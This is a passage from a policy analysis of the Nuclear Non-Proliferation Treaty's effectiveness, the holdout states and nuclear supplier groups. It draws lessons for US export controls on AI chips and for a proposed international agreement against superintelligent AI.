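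The argument is strongest for allies such as Taiwan, where researchers can trace particular threats to particular decisions. But Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, points out that Gavin's list of methods also includes civil nuclear cooperation and stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries. If so many policies count as efforts to stop proliferation, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory. Nuti adds that when preventing proliferation conflicted with winning the Cold War, the Cold War usually came first. Washington tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s, for example.

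Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, explains that sanctions may have worked better than their record suggests, because the record omits the weapons programmes that the threat of sanctions deterred. Congress made that threat credible in the late 1970s, which gave states that depended on American trade, aid or arms good reason never to start a programme. The states that started one anyway mostly had little to lose or expected Washington not to punish them. Sanctions therefore fell on the governments least likely to give in, and usually failed.

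In the thesis *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place, and attributes most of the decline in proliferation to the deterrent effect of sanctions. Case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan suggest that sanctions can also stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. But dependence on the United States often comes with American protection, which gives a state less reason to want a bomb. Most industrial countries had also joined the treaty by the late 1970s. Sanctions probably account for part of the decline, but their effect is difficult to separate from those of American protection and treaty membership.

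A fourth group of researchers emphasises norms, meaning shared ideas about how a respectable state behaves. Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that the treaty had changed what it meant to have a bomb. France joined a small group of great powers when it tested one in 1960, whereas Ukraine would have joined states regarded as outlaws if it had kept its weapons in the 1990s. The accessions of Cuba and China fit this account. Ukraine fits less well than Sagan's comparison suggests, because it also received money and assurances. Norms seem to matter most when a government already has little use for the weapon.

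If superpower cooperation was essential to the treaty, the treaty is now weaker. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation the treaty rested on. Nearly universal membership does not replace that cooperation, because members that comply willingly still need someone to restrain those that don't.

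### Whether membership reduced weapons programmes

States that did not want nuclear weapons had the least to lose by signing, which is the selection problem that von Stein raised about the IMF's Article VIII. Suppose that 90 of 100 states never want a bomb and join, while the other ten want one and stay out. If five of those ten succeed, half the outsiders will have built a bomb and no member will have. The treaty would look extremely effective even if it had not influenced any government.

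The opposite case is also realistic. A government that wants a bomb might join under pressure from an ally, then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. Or new leaders might regret their predecessors' signature but be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing their plans. Either government would have every reason to hide that it wants weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes these possibilities and notes that all such states look the same in the data.

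Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem directly. Each of their observations covered one country in one year. Like Simmons and Hopkins, they matched members with similar non-members, in this case countries whose measurable characteristics made them about equally likely to have ratified the treaty.

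In the matched sample of comparable countries, the probability of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire them.

Matching can remove only the differences that researchers can measure. If two countries had the same income, enemies and allies but only one joined the treaty, their choices suggest that their governments wanted different things. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of their result, but a secret wish for a bomb could be that large. Members that join in bad faith can bias the result the other way, by making the treaty look less effective than it is for the rest. Iraq, for example, pursued weapons in secret while it was a member.

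The data are also thin. Few countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and governments hide when their programmes began and ended, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is still the best available, and it makes it less likely that the treaty merely attracted states with no interest in weapons. A nearly sixfold difference is probably too large to attribute to membership alone. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the legal promise from that of the inspections that come with it, and the inspections may matter a great deal. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

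A treaty that mostly attracts willing states can still help its members decide which other states to watch. Kaplow (2015) argues that a state's record of joining nonproliferation agreements reveals its preferences, and that other governments consider this record when they decide whether to punish a violation.

Another statistical study, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, followed states as they started, completed or abandoned weapons programmes. It found that the nonproliferation regime discouraged states without a programme from starting one, but made states that already had a programme less likely to give it up. Miller found much the same for sanctions, which deterred new programmes but rarely stopped existing ones. If both are right, it mattered a great deal how far a country's weapons programme had got by the time the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Israel had secretly acquired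 the ability to build a bomb about a year earlier.

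## The states that stayed outside the nuclear treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, broke the rules and announced that it was leaving. South Sudan is also outside the treaty, but it became independent only in 2011 and has never had a weapons programme. Its absence makes no difference to the treaty's purpose, so it is not a holdout.

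### India's refusal and its tests

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. During the treaty negotiations, India asked the nuclear powers for a guarantee against nuclear attack but got none it considered reliable. The treaty would have let China keep its weapons while forbidding India from having any. India publicly objected that this was unfair. Forty years later, Mukherjee (2008), then foreign minister, was still making this case in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, calling for the "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination" of nuclear weapons.

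In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civil use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and a 1978 American law allowed sales of reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear facilities. France took over supplying fuel for an American-built power station near Mumbai, but India had trouble buying much else, and its reactors ran short of uranium for years. The weapons programme needed far less uranium and continued. The restrictions therefore mostly harmed the civil programme, which other countries did not object to.

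India carried out five more tests on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six of its own on 28 and 30 May (Cronin, 1998, *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*). American law left President Clinton little choice about sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association, the law ended most aid, banned exports of sensitive technology, cut off government credit and barred American banks from lending to either government. The administration expected the two countries to lose billions of dollars.

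India and Pakistan lost much less. Rediff's *Sanctions Have Little Impact On India, Pak* (1999) reports an official American estimate that the sanctions had cost India as little as $320 million and Pakistan $57 million, because Japanese, European and other Asian suppliers replaced American ones. Each figure was less than 0.1 percent of the country's annual output.

The sanctions also hurt American exporters. The Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* recounts that wheat growers feared losing sales to Pakistan, and that Congress began to undo the sanctions in early July, less than two months after India's first test. In October Congress let the president waive many of the remaining restrictions for a year. President George W. Bush removed the last of them in September 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India and Pakistan* (2003). The sanctions therefore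 did not meet Nordhaus's condition that members must be able to penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves.

### The 2008 exemption

In July 2005, President Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced a deal. India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors, and the United States would sell it reactors and fuel. Washington saw India as a large market and a counterweight to China. India's plan raised the number of power reactors open to inspection from six to 14, out of 22 existing and planned. The other eight reactors and the weapons facilities stayed closed.

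The Nuclear Suppliers Group also had to agree, because its rules barred most sales to states that, like India, kept some facilities closed to inspectors. Its 45 members failed to agree in August 2008, leaving in place what RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008) called a 34-year ban. Two weeks later, they adopted an American draft by consensus, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had objected.

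The exemption let members sell nuclear material and equipment to India's inspected civil facilities. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists India's promises, including wider access for inspectors, export controls that matched the group's, and a policy of not passing on the technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. India would also continue its voluntary halt to testing. But Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) points out that the text did not directly mention future Indian tests, so it set no automatic penalty for testing.

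Supporters of the exemption, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that it brought India under at least some of the rules. India had shown for decades that it would not join the treaty, so without the deal the eight additional reactors it opened to inspection would probably have stayed closed. But the deal required fairly little change from India. It had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998 and had no record of selling enrichment technology, so its main new concession was to let inspectors into reactors that its weapons programme could spare.

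Critics thought the exemption showed that states could benefit from holding out. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called it a "nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India would receive trade that other states had earned by giving up nuclear weapons, and foreign fuel for its power stations would let it save its own scarce uranium for bombs. WILPF went further and said the exemption violated the treaty, which is doubtful because Article III requires safeguards only on the material sold. The exemption is harder to reconcile with the principles that members adopted in 1995, which called for new sales only to states that accept inspections of all their nuclear material.

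India benefited from holding out. Since receiving its exemption, it has bought uranium from Kazakhstan, Canada and Russia, and by independent estimates it had about 180 warheads in 2025. But no member has left the treaty to seek the same terms, and when Pakistan asked for a similar deal, Washington refused. Few states could offer what India did, a market of over a billion people and help in balancing China. The exemption is therefore a useful precedent mainly for large holdouts, which are also the states a club most needs.

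India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016 with American support, and Pakistan applied about a week later. China objected to admitting a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and because the group decides by consensus, India's application stalled. Membership would also have given India a veto over Pakistan's entry. Between 2016 and 2018, India joined three other supplier groups, none of which includes China. They cover missiles, conventional arms, and chemical and biological materials.

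### Pakistan and the value of a useful ally

Pakistan voted for the treaty's text in 1968 but said it would join only if India did. Without India, the treaty gave Pakistan no protection from the country it feared most. Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971, when its eastern half became Bangladesh. Its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, ordered work on a bomb the following January, more than two years before India's first nuclear test.

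The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment programme. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and Pakistan became the main route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. By 1981, Washington had offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. From 1985, a US law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990. By then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and the United States stopped the aid again and held back fighter jets that Pakistan had paid for.

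Pakistan was far more vulnerable to sanctions than India when it tested in 1998. It had $30 billion in foreign debt and only $600 million in currency reserves, according to Dawn's *The cat-and-mouse game of US sanctions on nuclear Pakistan*. A long ban on international lending could have cost it much more than the $57 million estimate. But in November, Clinton allowed American officials to support IMF and World Bank loans to Pakistan, as Morrow and Carriere (1999) describe. Washington eased the sanctions because it feared what might happen if a country with nuclear weapons went bankrupt.

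Pakistan lost years of aid and arms, and most suppliers still won't sell it nuclear technology. It never got the general exemption that India did, but China has built power reactors there, so a single supplier has met much of the same need.

### Israel's silence

Israel also voted for the treaty's text in 1968. By then it had built a reactor and a plutonium plant near Dimona with French help. Its Arab neighbours greatly outnumbered it and had fought three wars against it, and it had no formal alliance with the United States. Israeli governments say they would discuss a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction only after a lasting regional peace. They also doubt that treaty membership restrains their enemies, since the IAEA has found Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran in breach of their obligations.

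Only the United States had enough influence to change Israel's mind. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that American support was at risk unless Israel let American scientists inspect Dimona properly. They made several visits but found no proof of a weapons programme. In 1968, American officials tried to make the sale of 50 Phantom jets conditional on Israel joining the treaty, but President Johnson approved the sale without that condition. A year later, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it to join.

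Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, although independent estimates give it about 90 warheads. Its silence makes it easier for the United States to avoid imposing the sanctions it placed on India and Pakistan in 1998, which apply when a country sets off a nuclear device. Staying outside the treaty prevents Israel from buying power reactors from most suppliers, but this loss is small compared with the $3.8 billion a year in military aid that the United States promised it for 2019 to 2028. Israel's absence also limits inspections in Egypt, which joined the treaty in 1981 but refuses to give inspectors wider access while Israel remains outside.

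### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying it with power reactors, which never arrived. North Korea did not admit inspectors until 1992, years after its deadline, and their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared.

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. Article X allows a member to leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject threaten its supreme interests (Flatoff, 2026, *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*). The member must give three months' notice and describe those events. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The following year, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors from an American-led group. That deal collapsed in late 2002,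 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

Flatoff calls North Korea's withdrawal illegal because it lacked proper notice, but the treaty's members have never settled North Korea's status. The UN Security Council did not punish the withdrawal itself, and adopted its first broad sanctions on the country only after it tested a bomb in October 2006.

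Those sanctions eventually became about as severe as trade penalties get. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned most North Korean exports and capped oil imports. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018, but North Korea kept its weapons. China, which handles over 90 percent of North Korea's trade, wanted to restrain its neighbour without causing its collapse. In March 2024, Russia, which was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

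### Iran, a member that inspectors cannot check

Iran has been a member of the treaty since 1970, but inspectors can no longer verify most of its nuclear activities. An opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and the UN imposed sanctions from 2006. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in a 2015 agreement that relaxed the sanctions. President Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018, and Iran eventually resumed the activities it had given up, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

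On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Just before the attacks, inspectors estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency can no longer give the stockpile's size or location. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025. It agreed in September on how inspections would resume, then cancelled the arrangement in November, on the day the board demanded information about the uranium.

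The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days they had allowed for negotiating a final agreement ran out in August. A month later, Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) described the fate of the talks as unclear. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, inspectors had been given access only to the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. They had also not yet inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

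A member of Iran's parliament introduced a bill in March that would require Iran to withdraw from the treaty. Flatoff quotes a parliamentary spokesman complaining that membership "has had no benefit for us". In September, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, Mohsen Rezaei, said the decision would depend on American behaviour. The foreign ministry confirmed on 23 November that Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, according to Ayna.az's *Rəsmi Tehran* (2026).

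Iran can bargain by threatening to leave the treaty. Actually leaving would probably be less useful, since it would give the United States and Israel a new justification for attacking. Iran could also stay in and keep inspectors away. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* raises the possibility that Iran will follow North Korea and hide its work until it is ready to test a weapon.

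The Israeli and American bombing of Iran may lead other governments with powerful enemies to decide that treaty membership reveals their facilities without protecting them. Iran had declared the main facilities that the two countries bombed, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting them. North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not suffered a similar attack. A member that complies fully has less to fear than Iran, which was in breach of its obligations, but it might still reach the same conclusion.

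### The failed review conference of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, warned in April that the war would make their next discussion of compliance even more political. Diplomats from 130 states then met in New York for four weeks, but the meeting ended on 22 May without an agreed document.

The main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said there were disagreements over other sections too, and never put the text to the members for a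 decision.

The 11th review conference was the third in a row to fail. In 2015, the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026) argues in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that review conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes. That might produce more agreed documents, but regional disputes are also the main reason some states want nuclear weapons. Two of the three failures involved Israel, which has not joined the treaty and so has no seat among the members and no treaty obligations they can review.

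Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", whereas RIA Novosti reported that Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy. The treaty's obligations continue without a final document. Because any member can block one, a failed conference does not show that most members are unhappy with the treaty. No member left after the conference, but *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found in November that members were still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

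### Why the penalties failed

The four states that built weapons outside the treaty all faced enemies they considered a threat to their survival. All four also had a powerful partner that weakened the pressure on them.

| State | Main threat | Main penalty | Who weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | China and Pakistan | Limits on nuclear trade from 1974 | France, then the United States |
| Pakistan | India | Loss of American aid | The United States and China |
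| Israel | Neighbouring states | American pressure in the 1960s | The United States |
| North Korea | The United States and South Korea | UN sanctions from 2006 | China, then Russia |

A serious threat was not enough by itself to keep a state out of the treaty. South Korea and Taiwan also had dangerous neighbours, but they gave way to American pressure. The United States had similar influence over Israel and some over Pakistan, but put other goals first. The treaty relied on each superpower to restrain its own side, and these cases show how easily a superpower makes an exception when it needs a partner in a war or a counterweight to a rival.

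The penalties might have had more effect if they had come earlier, as Miller's findings on sanctions suggest. The toughest sanctions on North Korea came a decade after its first test. By then, complying would have meant giving up a weapon that its government believed was keeping it safe.

A few holdouts can encourage or help other states to pursue nuclear weapons. India's nuclear programme strengthened Pakistan's reasons for having its own, and a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, all of which were members of the treaty when the sales began. Even many accessions by states like Bhutan could not make up for that. Still, the spread was limited. Japan and South Korea have not built nuclear weapons in response to North Korea's, nor has Egypt in response to Israel's.

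A ban on developing superintelligent AI would have less room for holdouts than the nuclear treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement worldwide, the next country might catch up within a couple of years. The paper predicts that a coalition of the United States and China would attract nearly every other state and suppress dangerous development in the rest. The nuclear precedent gives some support to the prediction that most states would join, but much less to the prediction that the coalition could suppress development in the holdouts.

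## Denying technology to outsiders, from nuclear suppliers to AI chips

In 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London to agree on common rules for nuclear exports. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the group let the others coordinate with an exporter that the treaty did not cover. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to impose similar controls on the chips used to train frontier AI.

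### How a supplier group works

Suppliers can free-ride on one another. If one country refuses to sell enrichment equipment to a suspicious customer, a competitor can profit by making the sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026) describes how members try to prevent this.

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group share a control list. One part covers items designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and the other covers dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses. To buy the nuclear items, a government must give formal assurances about their use, guard them against theft, and ask the seller before passing the most sensitive ones to a third country. Since 1992, a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status has also had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, not just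 on what it buys.

Members also notify one another when they refuse to sell a dual-use item. If Germany turns down an order for a machine tool and the buyer then tries Japan, Japanese officials must consult Germany before approving it. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which limits exports of rockets and drones that can carry large payloads, has a similar "no-undercut" policy. Such a policy depends on prompt reporting, but American government auditors found in 2002 that 65 percent of the regime's members were not reporting refusals on time, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* adds that slow reporting continued afterwards.

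Neither group is based on a treaty, and each government decides on export licences under its own laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Its members agree on rules by consensus, so any member can block a change or keep an applicant out, as China has done with India.

### Growth with little reward for joining

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, only three more than in 2008, when it exempted India from its main safeguards condition. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with the G7 countries and now has 35 members. According to the joining dates it publishes, 32 of them had joined by 1998, and the only new member since 2004 is India, which joined in 2016.

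Members of these groups don't get easier access to technology. The missile regime's members have stated that membership gives no right to buy technology from another member and no duty to sell it. The nuclear group applies its conditions to members and outsiders alike. Members do get information about suspicious buyers and a say in the rules, but these benefits are modest compared with access to a large market.

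Political change in the joining countries probably explains more of the growth in membership than the benefits of joining do. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic joined the Missile Technology Control Regime after the Cold War. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined between 1993 and 1995, as they were giving up their most worrying military programmes or opening them to inspection.

Other states follow the rules without being members. MTCR's *Membership* lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as less formal ones. A state can adopt the nuclear group's guidelines by writing to the IAEA. This gives it no rights in the group but counts in its favour if it later applies to join. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to control exports that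 could help build weapons of mass destruction, and copying an existing control list is an easy way to comply.

This arrangement extends the rules to more states without giving them a veto. The European Leadership Network notes that many states outside the nuclear group could export useful technology, but that admitting more of them makes consensus harder to reach. Adherence is voluntary, however, and the group does not check whether states that declare adherence follow the rules.

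### When denial works and how it fails

Denial is most effective when there are few suppliers, no good substitutes and no quick way to make the technology at home.

In the 1980s, Argentina was developing the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres. Egypt and Iraq helped pay for it, and a network of European companies supplied much of the expertise. Several of those companies' home governments belonged to the missile regime and tightened their export controls after 1987. Egypt withdrew in 1989, and Argentina cancelled the project in the early 1990s. Few suppliers had the expertise, so Argentina would have struggled to replace the Europeans. But President Menem also wanted good relations with Washington, so denial only partly explains the cancellation.

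Iraq had trouble buying centrifuges to enrich uranium, so it also built calutrons, electromagnetic enrichment machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and later described in public documents. Iraq could make many of the parts from ordinary industrial goods. Inspectors found the machines only after the 1991 Gulf War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says it created its dual-use list partly because an unnamed treaty member had used uncontrolled goods to build controlled ones, a description that fits Iraq.

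India's space programme shows how long home production can take. In 1991, a Soviet agency agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States said the deal broke the missile regime's rules and imposed sanctions on both countries' space agencies in 1992. Russia agreed in 1993 to supply finished engines without the technology. India first flew its own version successfully in January 2014, about two decades later.

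The United States gave Russia an incentive to cooperate in 1993 by opening part of the commercial satellite launch market to Russian rockets and bringing Russia into the space station project. Russia, an outside supplier that gained these benefits by accepting the missile regime's rules, joined the regime in 1995. India, the customer, joined only after it could make the engine itself.

Smugglers can evade a supplier group's controls even when all its members follow the rules. A. Q. Khan's network ordered parts from companies in countries where officials were not looking for such orders. In October 2003, American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A company in Malaysia had made the parts, and the network had sent them through Dubai.

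A member can also go against the group. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and later agreed to build two more power reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China argued that it had promised the reactors before it joined. Other members doubted this, but the group works by consensus, so it has no way to punish a member.

Denial can even encourage the work it is supposed to prevent. After the United States restricted supplies of enriched uranium in the late 1970s, Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which it revealed in 1983. The government already wanted technological independence, but the restrictions helped it justify the expense.

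### Why chips look easy to control

AI chips meet the first condition for denial better than nuclear equipment does. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, describes the supply chain:

| Step | Main companies | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML | Netherlands |
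| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list. Each item on that list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips are also hard to stockpile because a newer generation soon makes them uncompetitive.

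Substitutes are a bigger weakness. An AI company can use a larger number of inferior chips, rent better ones abroad or find a more efficient way to train its models. The first US controls covered chips that were both powerful and very fast at exchanging data with one another, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result in China as the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model behind R1, the reasoning system that drew worldwide attention in January 2025.

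Making AI chips at home is slow because a country has to master several difficult industries at once. That difficulty would stop most countries for good, but it might only delay China, which has a huge market, many engineers and a government willing to absorb losses, advantages that Argentina and Iraq lacked.

### American rules and allied cooperation

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the restrictions to Nvidia's H800 chip. In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more types of chipmaking equipment.

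The United States could not enforce the equipment controls alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing supplier group for dual-use technology, was no help because it includes Russia and decides by consensus. The United States instead negotiated directly with the Dutch and Japanese governments and reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and new Dutch controls on lithography machines followed in September.

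Belfield attributes their cooperation to shared concern about China's capabilities and to the politics of their alliances with the United States. They may also have wanted to keep Washington from making the decision for them. American law can apply to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and the December 2024 rule extended this power to more chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. The rule therefore rewarded allies for writing similar controls and penalised those that did not.

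Chinese chipmakers stocked up on equipment during these negotiations. Their imports of Dutch lithography machines rose sharply in 2023, before the new controls took full effect. Although chips may be hard to stockpile, a lithography machine can work for many years.

A US-led supply-chain pact dates only from December 2025, and the chip controls still lack the Nuclear Suppliers Group's common control list, notices of refused exports and consensus rule. The United States can therefore act quickly, but it can also reverse its policy without other countries' agreement.

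### Two years of reversals

| Date | What the US government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with licence requirements for most of the world | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Blocked sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | Said it would allow H20 sales again | Looser |
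| November 2025 | Suspended new controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began considering sales of some better chips to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted chip sales to data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) was part of a trade truce with China, which postponed new export controls on rare earths in exchange. Manufacturers of electronics, cars and weapons need these metals. China dominates their processing, so it could retaliate when denied technology by restricting their export.

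Until January 2026, the US government by default refused applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the rule's conditions, which include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote use.

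After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from ordering the chip. Washington had cut off and restored the supply within a few months, which gave the Chinese government good reason to want a domestic one.

The latest change covers renting, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often use one over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply data centres abroad that sell significant amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them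 on. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence.

Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or worse treatment under American export controls, which amounts to a non-member penalty aimed at third countries. The threat may persuade them to police their data centres, since most have far more to lose than China does. But they have no say in the rules, and American-owned companies there are exempt from the new licence requirement if they file reports. That could make Chinese chips more attractive to local companies once enough are available.

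### How much computing power reaches China

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips if each draws between 1.5 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The writers' firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on the chip industry, and much of the evidence behind the estimate is private.

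In public trade figures, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment by value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap comes from accounting. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it first goes, so a Taiwanese-made server shipped through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

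Their price data are more persuasive. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling relatively small, but that is no longer true if the actual figure is even half the newer estimate.

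Chips are still scarce in China. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market in November. Buyers would not pay such prices if smugglers could meet demand. Nvidia was also requiring its overseas cloud partners to meet a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. After the November rule, according to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

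China's own production is harder to measure. In June 2025, the head of the Commerce Department's export control office told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Huawei reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Some of its earlier output was not domestic, because TSMC had unknowingly made processors for it through another Chinese company. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. Even at the planned rate, Huawei would need more than a year to match the number of smuggled chips implied by the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, and its chips are less powerful.

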